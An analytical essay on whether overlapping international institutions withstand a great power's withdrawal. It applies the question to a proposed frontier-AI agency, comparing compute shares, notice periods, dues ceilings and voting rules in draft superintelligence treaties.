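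Elinor Ostrom, in *Polycentricity, Complexity, and the Commons*, applied the same reasoning to rules for coastal fisheries. Suppose one rule change in ten is a mistake. If a single agency regulates the whole coast, one change in ten harms the whole coast. If three authorities each regulate a part of it, all three will make a mistake together only 1 time in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Ostrom gives 1 in 100, which would be right for two authorities, but the error does not affect her argument. The argument requires the authorities to be "genuinely independent," as she says.

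Ostrom called a system polycentric if it has several authorities at different scales, each with considerable freedom to make its own rules. One example in Ostrom (1999) is lobster fishing in Maine, where local groups known as harbor gangs control who may fish where, and state law protects breeding lobsters. When stocks were very low in the late 1920s and many fishermen were ignoring the rules, the state threatened to close the fishery. By the late 1930s compliance and stocks had recovered.

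Ostrom later argued for a polycentric approach to climate change, and *The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2023) lists institutional resilience among the approach's advantages. But a Maine fisherman who falls out with a harbor gang still has to obey state law. International institutions lack that safeguard, because no higher authority can make a great power comply with a treaty it has left.

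*The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Keohane and Victor, 2010) made the best-known case for overlap among international institutions. A regime complex is a loosely linked set of institutions that deal with the same issue, none of them in charge. For climate change, the set included the UN climate convention, the Montreal Protocol on gases that damage the ozone layer, several World Bank funds and the G20. Keohane and Victor argued that such a set can be more flexible and adaptable than any single comprehensive treaty that governments would realistically accept. For example, the World Bank went ahead with a fund to reduce deforestation while UN talks on the subject stalled.

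Keohane and Victor's argument is about adapting to uncertainty, not surviving an exit, and it applies only if the institutions meet standards such as coherence and accountability. In his lecture *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2010), Keohane granted that an ideal comprehensive regime would be better. In the published article, Keohane and Victor (2011) saw little reason to expect the emerging set of climate institutions to cut emissions fast enough to limit warming to 2°C.

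Overlapping institutions can also make it easier for a major power to leave one of them. After rejecting the Kyoto Protocol, the Bush administration formed the Asia Pacific Partnership, a club of six countries that worked on low-carbon technology. The club kept the United States working with China and India, but it also gave Washington an alternative to Kyoto. According to Keohane and Victor, the partnership never reached its potential, partly because some American officials opposed any effort to limit warming.

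### How much protection four bodies give

Suppose that a great power belongs to four bodies and has a 30% chance of leaving each one over the next decade. If it decides about each one independently, the chance that it leaves all four is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.8%. If one political event decides all four cases, such as the election of a government that dislikes all four bodies, the chance is 30%, the same as its chance of leaving a single central agency. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several backups that seemed independent, as when an airliner runs out of fuel and loses both engines.

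The truth is probably between these cases. The last column below is based on a 10% chance that the power decides to leave every body at once, plus separate risks that bring its total chance of leaving each body to 30%.

| Number of bodies the power leaves | Separate decisions | One decision | Separate decisions plus a 10% chance of a blanket exit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24% | 70% | 33% |
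| One | 41% | 0% | 38% |
| Two | 26% | 0% | 16% |
| Three | 8% | 0% | 3% |
| All four | 0.8% | 30% | 10% |

The power leaves an average of 1.2 bodies in every column, so dividing the work does not reduce the expected number of exits. It does make small losses more common and a total loss rarer. With separate decisions, the power leaves at least one body 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a single agency.

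In the last column, nearly all of the risk of a total loss comes from the possibility of a blanket exit. Adding four more bodies would lower the total risk only from 10.2% to 10.0%. Beyond the first few backups, making a blanket exit less likely is more useful than creating more bodies.

Backups can also affect each other's work. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) criticizes earlier studies for treating each agency's behavior as fixed, when agencies choose how much effort to make. If one inspectorate catches 90% of violations, two working independently at that standard would miss only 1%. But if each makes less effort because the other exists, and catches only 60%, together they would miss 16%, compared with 10% for a single careful inspectorate.

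### The order to leave 66 bodies

The American order of 7 January 2026 is the best recent test of whether exits are independent. The order, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), lists 35 bodies outside the UN system and 31 inside it. These 66 exits were not independent decisions, because they all came from one review, ordered by President Trump in February 2025, of every international organization and treaty that the United States belonged to.

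The table sorts the list by subject, though a few bodies could go in more than one row.

| Subject | Outside the UN | In the UN | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climate, energy and environment | 11 | 5 | 16 |
| Development, trade and regional cooperation | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Peace and security | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Law, democracy, human rights and gender | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Education, research, culture and UN administration | 5 | 4 | 9 |
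| Commodities | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Climate, energy and environment is the largest group, and it includes several bodies that might have backed each other up. The order covers the climate convention, the IPCC and a smaller institute for research on global change in the Americas. It also covers five bodies that promote clean energy or coordinate work on it: the International Renewable Energy Agency, the International Solar Alliance, a renewable energy policy network, a compact on carbon-free electricity, and UN Energy. In forestry, it covers the UN program on deforestation and the International Tropical Timber Organization. A year earlier, the United States had given notice that it would leave the Paris Agreement.

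A list of exits exaggerates this pattern because it leaves out the overlapping institutions that the United States stayed in. The order does not mention the World Bank, the International Energy Agency or the Montreal Protocol, which some research credits with reducing greenhouse gases much more than the Kyoto Protocol did.

But a government can stay in a body and still oppose its climate work. According to IDDRI, the US Treasury secretary said in April 2025 that the country would remain in the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund if the Fund dropped its work on climate, gender and social issues and the Bank resumed investing in fossil fuels.

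Overlap may even have made some bodies easier targets for withdrawal. Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) reports that the American government described the 66 bodies as, among other things, "redundant in their scope." The government gave no reasons for individual bodies, so we can't tell which ones it considered duplicates. IDDRI, which wants more international cooperation, also thinks too many bodies with overlapping mandates are competing for limited public money.

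### What the order left alone

The order was less sweeping than its list of 66 entries makes it appear. Most of the entries are informal groups or offices within the UN rather than organizations or treaties, as Verfassungsblog points out. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas add that two of them, the UN University and a board of UN agency heads, have no member states, so the United States has no membership to give up. Their count of only a handful of formal organizations may be slightly low, since the renewable energy agency and several others on the list also have founding treaties and secretariats. But even a dozen would be only 13% of the roughly 90 that the United States belongs to.

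For UN bodies, the order defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law allows. Regular UN dues help pay for many of these offices, and the United States still owes those dues, though it has often not paid them.

The direct financial loss was also fairly small. IDDRI estimates that all the exits announced between January 2025 and January 2026 accounted for 4% of what the United States gave international organizations in 2023. Funding cuts did more damage than the exits, and IDDRI expects that American contributions in 2026 could be a quarter of their 2024 level.

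Those cuts can also weaken an institution and its backup at the same time. In August 2025 the government announced a $521 million cut to the State Department's contributions to international organizations. The cut affected the Pan American Health Organization, among others, although the United States had not left it. The most obvious backup for the WHO in the Americas was thus losing American money while the United States was leaving the WHO.

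The political scientist Brian Greenhill told Clary (2026), *Trump plans to pull the U.S. out of dozens of organizations*, that he was somewhat reassured that the United States had stayed in the UN as a whole, the World Bank, the IMF, NATO and the OECD. The order's exits were therefore concentrated in subjects that the administration disliked, rather than being a general retreat from international organizations. But those subjects are where backups are needed. Continued American membership in NATO, for example, does not provide a backup for a climate body, because a backup would have to work on climate.

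Over the past century, exits have usually been separate events. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that most involve one state's dissatisfaction with one organization. When exits do cluster, it is more often because one country leaves several organizations than because several countries leave one. Canada, for example, left three organizations after an austerity budget in the early 2010s. Between 1949 and 1952, the Soviet Union and other Eastern European states left several global bodies, including the WHO, UNESCO and the UN's food agency. Treating exits as independent may be reasonable in ordinary years, but not during geopolitical upheavals, when most of the clusters occurred.

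### When other treaties keep a leaver bound

Investment treaties provide the best evidence that overlap can limit the effect of an exit. Thousands of these treaties exist, mostly between two countries, and many let foreign companies sue a government before an international tribunal. Some governments came to resent these lawsuits and withdrew from some of their treaties. *Withdrawing from Investment Treaties but Protecting Investment* (Peinhardt and Wellhausen, 2016) found that foreign investors in those countries still kept most, if not all, of their international legal protection.

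A company can often route its investment through a country whose treaty is still in force. If a government ends its treaty with Germany, for example, a German company with a Dutch subsidiary may be able to sue under the Dutch treaty instead. Withdrawing from the convention behind the World Bank's arbitration center does not reduce a country's exposure to claims either, according to the Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment's *Breaking Free* (2024).

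This is a rare case in which overlap preserved coverage of the state that left. The coverage survived because the government had made similar promises in many treaties and had to end each one separately, while private companies had a strong financial interest in enforcing the rest. Overlap would not preserve coverage if a government ended all of its treaties. India moved in that direction from 2016, when it began to terminate most of its investment treaties.

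Some treaties also bind a state for years after it leaves. ESIL's *A Moral Holiday* explains that a state leaving the Energy Charter Treaty must protect foreign investments for another 20 years if they were made before it left. This rule protects against a blanket exit in a way that overlapping institutions cannot.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also cite recent studies by Haftel and Nadel and by Reinsberg as finding that economic crises and institutional overlap can both help an organization last longer. This is a little surprising, since governments short of money might be expected to close duplicate organizations first. But overlap may not be the cause, because important issues may attract both several organizations and lasting support. An organization's survival also does not show that it can do its job after a great power leaves.

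### Removing one state from a network

The damage from an exit depends on how the members are connected. Suppose that ten states each have a separate treaty with each of the others. If one state ends all of its treaties, 36 of the 45 remain, or 80%. Suppose instead that nine states each have a treaty only with the tenth, the hub. Eight of the nine treaties remain if an ordinary member leaves, but none remain if the hub leaves.

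Some connections matter much more than others, so counting them is not enough to judge whether an institution has absorbed an exit. The Open Skies Treaty kept 88% of its member pairs after the United States and Russia left, but it lost the most important ones.

Schuur and colleagues' study of Arctic carbon measurements used a better method, because it compared the network's coverage with and without the Russian sites. Researchers could test a treaty network this way by recording what each member contributes, such as inspectors, data or territory open to inspection, and recalculating the total with one member removed. In the Arctic, new North American sites would have made up for less than half of the loss, which suggests that substitutes work poorly when the departing state has something no other member has.

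### Which kinds of overlap help

Institutions can share members, functions or only funders, and each kind of overlap protects against a different risk.

| Kind of overlap | What it protects against | What it does not protect against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar work, different members | One power blocking or disabling the work everywhere | Loss of coverage, unless the leaver is still bound by another of the bodies |
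| Same issue, different functions | A dispute over one function stopping all the others | Loss of the function that the power left, or a decision to leave the whole issue |
| Similar work, same main funder | Mistakes and bad management in one body | The funder leaving or cutting its payments |

The United States could not block the substitute for the WTO's appeals body because the United States is not a member of it. For the same reason, the substitute cannot settle appeals in disputes with the United States.

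Differences in membership between institutions also help less if other states follow the great power out. Britain left UNIDO in 2012, and eight more states, including France, Belgium and Denmark, left over the next five years. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas call this a virtual domino effect, but note that states that leave at around the same time may simply share a complaint.

Institutions come closest to graceful degradation, losing functions in proportion to the damage, when separate bodies have different functions. A government that objects to emissions targets could leave the climate convention and still take part in the IPCC's scientific reports. But the IPCC cannot negotiate targets in the convention's place, and in January 2026 the United States decided to leave both.

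The convention and the IPCC also relied on the same funder, the United States. IDDRI warned that the American exit could leave a gap of around 22% in both budgets. Even bodies with separate staff and mandates may lose funding at the same time if they share a major donor. To reduce that risk, they would need different major donors, or reserves large enough to last until they found new donors.

Legal links between institutions can also undermine overlap. Only parties to the climate convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so leaving the convention would have taken the United States out of both even if it had never given separate notice for Paris. Different notice periods can help preserve overlap, because a single decision to leave several treaties takes effect in stages, and the government or its successor can still cancel the later exits. The order of January 2026 could take effect immediately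 for informal groups, but the United States remains a party to the climate convention until February 2027.

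## How much of frontier AI one state's exit would put out of reach

We can also roughly estimate the effect of an exit on frontier AI by removing a member and recalculating what is left. If every state joined an AI agency and the United States, China or both then left, the share of frontier AI in the remaining member states would depend heavily on who left, and also on whether we count chips or developers.

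### Where the chips are

Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, uses customs and production data in *Geopolitics of AI* to estimate where AI compute is located. It estimates that 72% of the compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18%.

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, also owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The 72% figure counts chips by location rather than owner, so its closeness to 71% is a coincidence. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* reports that Google alone holds about 25% of the compute sold since 2022, more than twice China's share.

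The largest sites are American too. Google, SpaceX, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have each owned the largest site at some point since August 2024, and Epoch AI finds that the record capacity has doubled every seven months. Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, China, has about 7% of the capacity of the current leader, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site's compute equals that of 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and expects it to reach 141,000 by February 2028. If the record keeps doubling at that pace, Horinger will then have about 3% of the largest site's capacity.

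China's share is the least certain of these figures. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese systems as lower bounds because little information about them is public. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. Stanford HAI (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, so China's share would be about 12%, or 9% to 17% across the range of smuggling estimates. The American share seems more certain, since an older Epoch count of large chip clusters also gave about three-quarters.

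### Coverage after an exit

To count developers, we first have to decide who is at the frontier. Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports that from 2023 to the end of 2025, every model that led the index was American, and Chinese models trailed by between four and 14 months, with an average of seven.

In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 on Epoch AI's scale. The only other developers within five points that spring were Anthropic, Google and Meta, all American like OpenAI. Widening the range to ten points adds three Chinese developers, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, and probably a fourth, DeepSeek. At the recent pace of progress, a gain of five points takes about four months and a gain of ten takes eight or nine.

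| Who leaves | Compute still inside | Developers still inside, within 5 points | Developers still inside, within 10 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 28% | 0 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
| China | 90% | 4 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 18% | 0 of 4 | 0 of 8 |

An American exit would put about seven times as much compute out of the agency's reach as a Chinese one, but the same number of developers by the looser count. Counting developers gives Z.ai the same weight as Google, although Google has far more chips. Measuring compute includes many chips that have nothing to do with building frontier models. Epoch AI thinks that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers.

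A chart by Dror Poleg, based on Epoch's database of notable models, attributes nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models to the United States and China. If both left, an agency could still inspect many data centers in the remaining 18%, but few or none where companies were training the strongest models.

The developer count is also sensitive to small changes. The margins of error for GPT-5.5 Pro and Moonshot's best model that spring overlap, so the order of the developers is not entirely certain. Adding one more American company, such as xAI, would lower the share left after an American exit from 50% to 44%. Compute shares probably change more slowly. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will have around 15% of compute, Europe 5% and other countries outside the United States 11%. That would leave the United States with 69%, barely less than now.

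### How the shares compare with earlier exits

The United States has never held so large a share of what an institution needed in the earlier cases.

| Institution | What is counted | American share | Left without the United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UNESCO | Dues | 22% | 78% |
| WHO | Dues | About 22% | 78% |
| Kyoto Protocol | Industrialized countries' emissions in 1990 | 36% | 64% |
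| AI agency | AI compute | 72% | 28% |

If an AI treaty required ratification by countries with 55% of the world's compute, modeled on Kyoto's rule for industrialized countries' emissions, it could take effect without China but not without the United States. If the US share of those emissions had been as large as its share of compute, Kyoto could not have taken effect even with Russia's ratification. By comparison, Australia accounted for only 30% of the world's bauxite when it left the producers' association.

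An AI agency's budget would be easier to protect than its access to data centers. If members paid dues on the UN's scale, a Chinese exit would remove about 20% of its budget but only 10% of the compute.

A Chinese exit might also leave the agency with more access to models than the table suggests. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud chips without relying on DeepSeek's own service. Most leading American models are closed, so outside testers need the company's cooperation, or at least an account. But testers can't download an open-weight model until it is released, and the download doesn't let them inspect how the developer is training the next one.

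### Leverage over a state that leaves

The remaining members would have some leverage, because neither leading power can make frontier chips in quantity without foreign suppliers. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes and on Japanese materials and equipment. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Taiwan is the main source of imported AI chips for both the United States and China, according to Haver Analytics.

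Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, compare the G7 countries and their partners with China at each stage of the AI industry. They find the G7 group dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing, China dominant in critical raw materials, and the two level in models. If the United States left, it would take much of the G7's strength with it.

Stopping chip deliveries would slow a departing state's growth in computing power without shutting down the chips it already has. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the state's total stock grew at the same rate, 100 units would become 250 in a year. A complete embargo would hold it at 100, or 40% of what it had planned. But if suppliers kept delivering until a one-year notice period ended, the state would already have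 its 250. Withholding lithography machines would take longer to have an effect, because existing chip factories could keep working as long as they could get parts and repairs.

The closest test of an embargo on a departing state is the American-led effort since 2022 to keep advanced chips and chip-making machines from China. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. Yet Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones. The controls have held back China's chip production far more than its models, so a similar embargo by the remaining members might do little to restrain the departing state's developers in the short run.

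Nobody has tried such an embargo on the United States, and it would be much harder than one on China. Taiwan depends on American arms, while TSMC and ASML both use American technology. The United States is also building chip factories at home. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in chip supply as the United States.

Several developments could weaken the leverage over China:

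- China is making more of its own chips. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* says that China met 41% of its own demand for AI chips in 2025, up from less than 10% in 2020. This is compatible with Huawei's tiny output relative to Nvidia's, because export controls have kept the Chinese market small.
- Memory may become less of a bottleneck. Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, but Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows.
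- The United States could relax its controls. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. So far Beijing has discouraged its companies from buying them, which suggests that it takes the risk of dependence seriously.

China also has leverage, because even the largest American developers have reason to obey a foreign government that controls something they want. Since February 2025, China has restricted exports of indium phosphide, a material used in the optical parts that link chips in data centers. In 2026 its regulators ordered Meta to undo its deal with Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, and DIGITIMES reported in June that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with the startup.

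The remaining members could use access to their markets in a similar way. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer models in Europe, wherever they are based. American developers have customers, offices and data centers across the remaining countries, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A government could require a safety test as a condition of doing business, and a company that refused would immediately lose revenue. This works best on companies with large foreign sales, and would not easily reach a model that a company uses only internally at home. Washington could also retaliate with tariffs, as it threatened to do over the shipping charge.

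### What a notice period allows

A year's notice gives a leading power time to get further ahead. Epoch AI finds that the best scores on its index have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a leader could add about 14 points during a 12-month notice period, or seven during a six-month one. For comparison, the best open-weight models have been about eight points behind the best closed ones in 2026. The treaty would still bind the departing state during the notice period, but that state might not comply. Russia stopped New START inspections well before that treaty expired.

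Outsiders can see some of what a state builds after it leaves. Epoch AI used satellite images showing moving fans on cooling towers and parked cars to work out when Horinger's buildings had opened. But its *AI data centers* covers sites with only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Satellite images also can't show whether a site's chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that to find out how China uses its compute, the American government needs something like the identity checks banks run on customers. An agency would need similar information about a state that had left, but would have no right to demand it.

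Models are easier to hide than buildings, and most public rankings cover only models that companies have released. Epoch's data for spring 2026, for example, include an unreleased mathematics system from Google DeepMind but give it no score. A company can use its best model for its own research long before selling access, and an agency outside the country might learn of the model only from the company or a whistleblower. The measured lag between American and Chinese models therefore compares only released ones, and the real gap could be larger or smaller, depending on which side holds back more.

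### Whether capability spreads fast enough

Some people think these shares exaggerate the importance of any one state, because others copy new capabilities within months. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, is good evidence for this view. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that K3 ranked third on an independent index, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI. *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (Axios, 2026) concluded that K3 had "all but erased" the American lead. Three months earlier, Caixin Global (2026) had reported a Stanford estimate that the top American and Chinese models differed in performance by only 2.7%. If these accounts are right, members that lost access to American models could soon study something nearly as capable.

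The size of the lag depends a good deal on who chooses the tests. DeepSeek's own results put its V4 model about two months behind the American frontier, while CAISI found a lag of about eight months. CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to lead, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, and some of the tests were not public, so developers could not easily have trained for them. Similarly, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the latest frontier models at cyberattack tasks. A safety agency would care more about that result than about the average.

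Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail by four months, and even that may be too low. The average gap is eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Followers may also depend on the leader. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, distinguish the AI capability China develops itself from what it gets from the United States, including through smuggled chips and distillation (training a model on a stronger one's answers). They ask what would happen if American companies slowed down, but their point also applies to an exit. If the United States left an agency and guarded its models more closely, the other members might fall further behind than past lags suggest.

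Fast copying of frontier AI would help an agency that studies or tests models, because the agency could make do with a slightly older model, but it would make limits on development harder to maintain. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that an American pause might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They think an agreement between the United States and China, if not enforced elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before developers in another country caught up. The faster capabilities spread, the more states such an agreement needs, and any of them could undermine it by leaving.

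## A central AI agency and a network of bodies under the same exits

Governments could regulate frontier AI through one agency with the power to inspect data centers, or through several smaller bodies for science, standards, inspection and emergencies. Researchers have drafted versions of both, and governments have begun to build parts of a network. The drafts describe members' duties in detail, but most include much less on how the remaining members would continue if the United States or China left.

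### The main designs

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) thought a central body would have more authority, duplicate less work and be easier for poorer countries to take part in. But it would be slow to create, and brittle because so much would depend on one institution. A decentralized system would fail as badly only if all its parts failed at once. They also expected that strict rules would deter the leading AI states from joining. They noted that negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement so that the United States could join, but its participation still proved temporary.

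Cihon and his coauthors took no side, but concluded that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation. Their point that a network's parts are unlikely to all break at once looks weaker since January 2026, when a single American withdrawal order covered 66 bodies. But the Bennett School's *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), based on 714 policy documents from four international organizations, still recommends cooperation in specific domains over a comprehensive agreement on principles.

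The most detailed designs for a central AI agency are two draft treaties to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. One, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency to track chips, check how their owners use them and restrict dangerous research. Under Article III, the agency's council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. A majority of the council could order a short-notice inspection.

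The other draft, by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), starts with a council of only two members, the United States and China. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the two would have to agree on every council decision, and both American and Chinese on-site inspectors would have to approve training runs above a certain size.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a joint project to build advanced AI rather than prevent it. The note, which its author calls a work in progress, models the project on Intelsat, the international satellite consortium. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and eight other founders, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would share 15%. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, and half of the project's data centers would be in the United States.

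### The bodies that exist in late 2026

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. China, Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July, days before the dialogue first met in Geneva (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)). Neither body can make binding rules. Scientific assessment can therefore begin over American objections, but inspecting companies in an unwilling country is much harder than publishing a report.

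National AI institutes that test models have had their own network since November 2024. The United States was one of its ten founding members, but China was not. The network is not based on a treaty, so a government can leave without notice.

China's main initiative is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 and eight more joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Its members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not the United States. WAICO deals only with civilian AI, and its priorities are training, technology sharing and support for UN work. Magliveras (2026) points out that WAICO needs only three ratifications to start work and could remain very small if the other signatories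 are slow to ratify.

In September 2026 Washington and Beijing also agreed to hold a bilateral dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

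| Body | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UN scientific panel | Voted against appointing its members | Voted in favor |
| Network of national AI institutes | Founding member | Not a founding member |
| WAICO | Not a member | Founder and host |
| Bilateral dialogue and incident channel | Taking part | Taking part |

A network of sorts therefore already exists, but the two powers support different parts of it. No part inspects how companies train frontier models, so if either power withdrew today, the world would lose some advice and cooperation but no inspections.

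### If the United States leaves

To compare the designs fairly, suppose that every state belongs to both and pays dues on the UN's scale. The central agency does all four jobs in the table below, while the network has a separate body for each. The ratings are judgments based on the earlier cases, and the shares of compute and developers come from Epoch AI's data.

| Function | Lost in either design | Left to a central agency | Left to a network | Closest earlier case |
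| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific assessment | 22% of dues; access to unreleased American models | Most: published research and scientists elsewhere | Most: the same, and a separate panel could keep American scientists | The IPCC, which was short of money but went on planning its reports |
| Standards | An American vote and American engineers | Some: rules that American companies may ignore | Most if the United States stays in the standards body, otherwise some | The ITU and ICAO, which the United States did not leave in January 2026 |
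| Inspection of training | Access to 72% of compute and all four developers closest to the frontier | Little: sites in other countries, while China still admits inspectors | Little: the same | Open Skies, which kept most of its members but lost its most useful flights |
| Emergency response | Prompt reports from American developers; any power to halt their models | Some: alerts among the remaining members | Some, or most if a separate hotline survives | The Washington–Moscow hotline, which outlasted New START |

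The network does better than the central agency at standards and emergencies, but only if the United States leaves selectively. A government that objects to foreign inspectors could quit the inspectorate and keep its seat in the standards body. If it rejected all international AI governance, it would leave every body at once, and the network would keep little more than the central agency would.

The central agency might cope better in one respect, because it could move money from less urgent work to inspections or emergencies, whereas separate bodies would each have to absorb their own loss. Separate bodies would also compete for the same scarce machine learning experts, a drawback that Cihon and colleagues mention.

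### If China leaves

| Function | Lost in either design | Left to a central agency | Left to a network | Closest earlier case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific assessment | 20% of dues; access to unreleased Chinese models | Most, including open-weight Chinese models | Most: the same | The WHO, which expanded while the Soviet Union was away |
| Standards | A Chinese vote, and perhaps other members to rival Chinese rules | Most | Most, and China might stay in a separate standards body | ICAO, where Russia remained after losing its council seat |
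| Inspection of training | Access to 10% of compute and four of the eight developers within ten points of the frontier | Most of the compute at first; little if the United States then refuses inspectors | The same | The CFE Treaty, which NATO's members suspended after Russia left |
| Emergency response | Prompt reports from Chinese developers | Some: alerts among the remaining members | Some, or most if a separate hotline survives | The Russian monitoring stations that stopped sending data in 2019 |

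In either design, the first exit from the inspectorate could well lead to a second, because each power would probably keep to its limits only while the other did, as in nuclear arms control. A Chinese exit would at first seem much less damaging than an American one, since the agency would still reach 90% of compute, but American companies would then press to be released from their limits.

If both left, the remaining members would have to pay 72% more (42/58) to restore the budget. Even then, their inspectors could reach only 18% of the world's compute.

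### Money, location and notice

Members could limit the financial damage before anyone leaves. The superintelligence treaty on the book's website provides for a ceiling on dues but lets the agency's council set the level. The table shows the effect of a 10% ceiling if members otherwise followed the UN's scale.

| Rise in the other members' dues | No 10% ceiling | 10% ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
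| When the agency starts, compared with the UN's scale | None | 38% |
| After the United States leaves | 28% | 13% |
| After both powers leave | 72% | 25% |

Under the ceiling, everyone except the United States and China pays more from the start, in return for a smaller shock later. The total they pay after both exits is the same with or without the ceiling, but the increase comes earlier, when governments can plan for it. The ceiling also weakens both powers' threats to stop paying.

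A reserve would serve a similar purpose. Replacing American dues of 22% for three years would take 66% of one year's budget, which members could save by adding 6.6% to their dues for ten years. UNESCO took longer than three years to raise more in voluntary contributions, which suggests that such a reserve might not be enough. It would at least give the agency time to cut spending carefully, but it would not help with access to data centers.

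The location of staff and data matters more for an AI agency than for most institutions. WAICO would be in serious trouble if China left, since it would lose its founder, its host and the only member with leading developers. An inspection agency would be safer with its headquarters in a smaller country and copies of its records in others, but great powers may refuse to let sensitive records leave their territory. In the MIRI draft, one way to protect code and training data is for inspectors to examine them in person at the developer's secure site. An agency that relied on this method would have few records of its own if the developer's country barred its inspectors.

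Under Forethought's more ambitious proposal for jointly built AI, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights (the numbers that make a trained model work), and two-thirds of the founders (six of nine) would have to agree to decrypt them. If the United States left, the other eight could still use the models, but the United States could not use them alone. All founders would also have switches that could shut down the project's data centers. This is the strongest protection in any of these designs, if it is technically feasible. But the United States could start again with its many other data centers, probably with help from the companies that had built the models.

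How much notice a member should give before withdrawing depends on which state the other members are worried about. Both superintelligence drafts require 12 months, so that the agency has time to deal with the departing state. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends only four months, because a state outside the agreement might obtain enough chips to catch up and members would need to respond in time. Companies have built a frontier data center in as little as four months. In an earlier study of 86 international agreements, 28% had notice periods of four months or less.

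Four months may be long enough to build a data center, but not to replace lost funding or negotiate new inspection rights. A longer notice period would allow more time for both, but if the departing state leads in AI, it could use that time to get further ahead unless inspectors can stop it.

### Decisions and benefits after an exit

An agency also needs to be able to make decisions without the absent state. The designs differ a good deal here.

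| Design | Voting rule | After an American exit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty on the book's website | Majority of a 15-member council; ten must be present | Decisions continue, with 14 members |
| MIRI draft | The United States and China must agree | China decides alone unless the council has added members |
| Forethought's project | Votes in proportion to ownership | No majority is possible unless the others cancel the American 52% |
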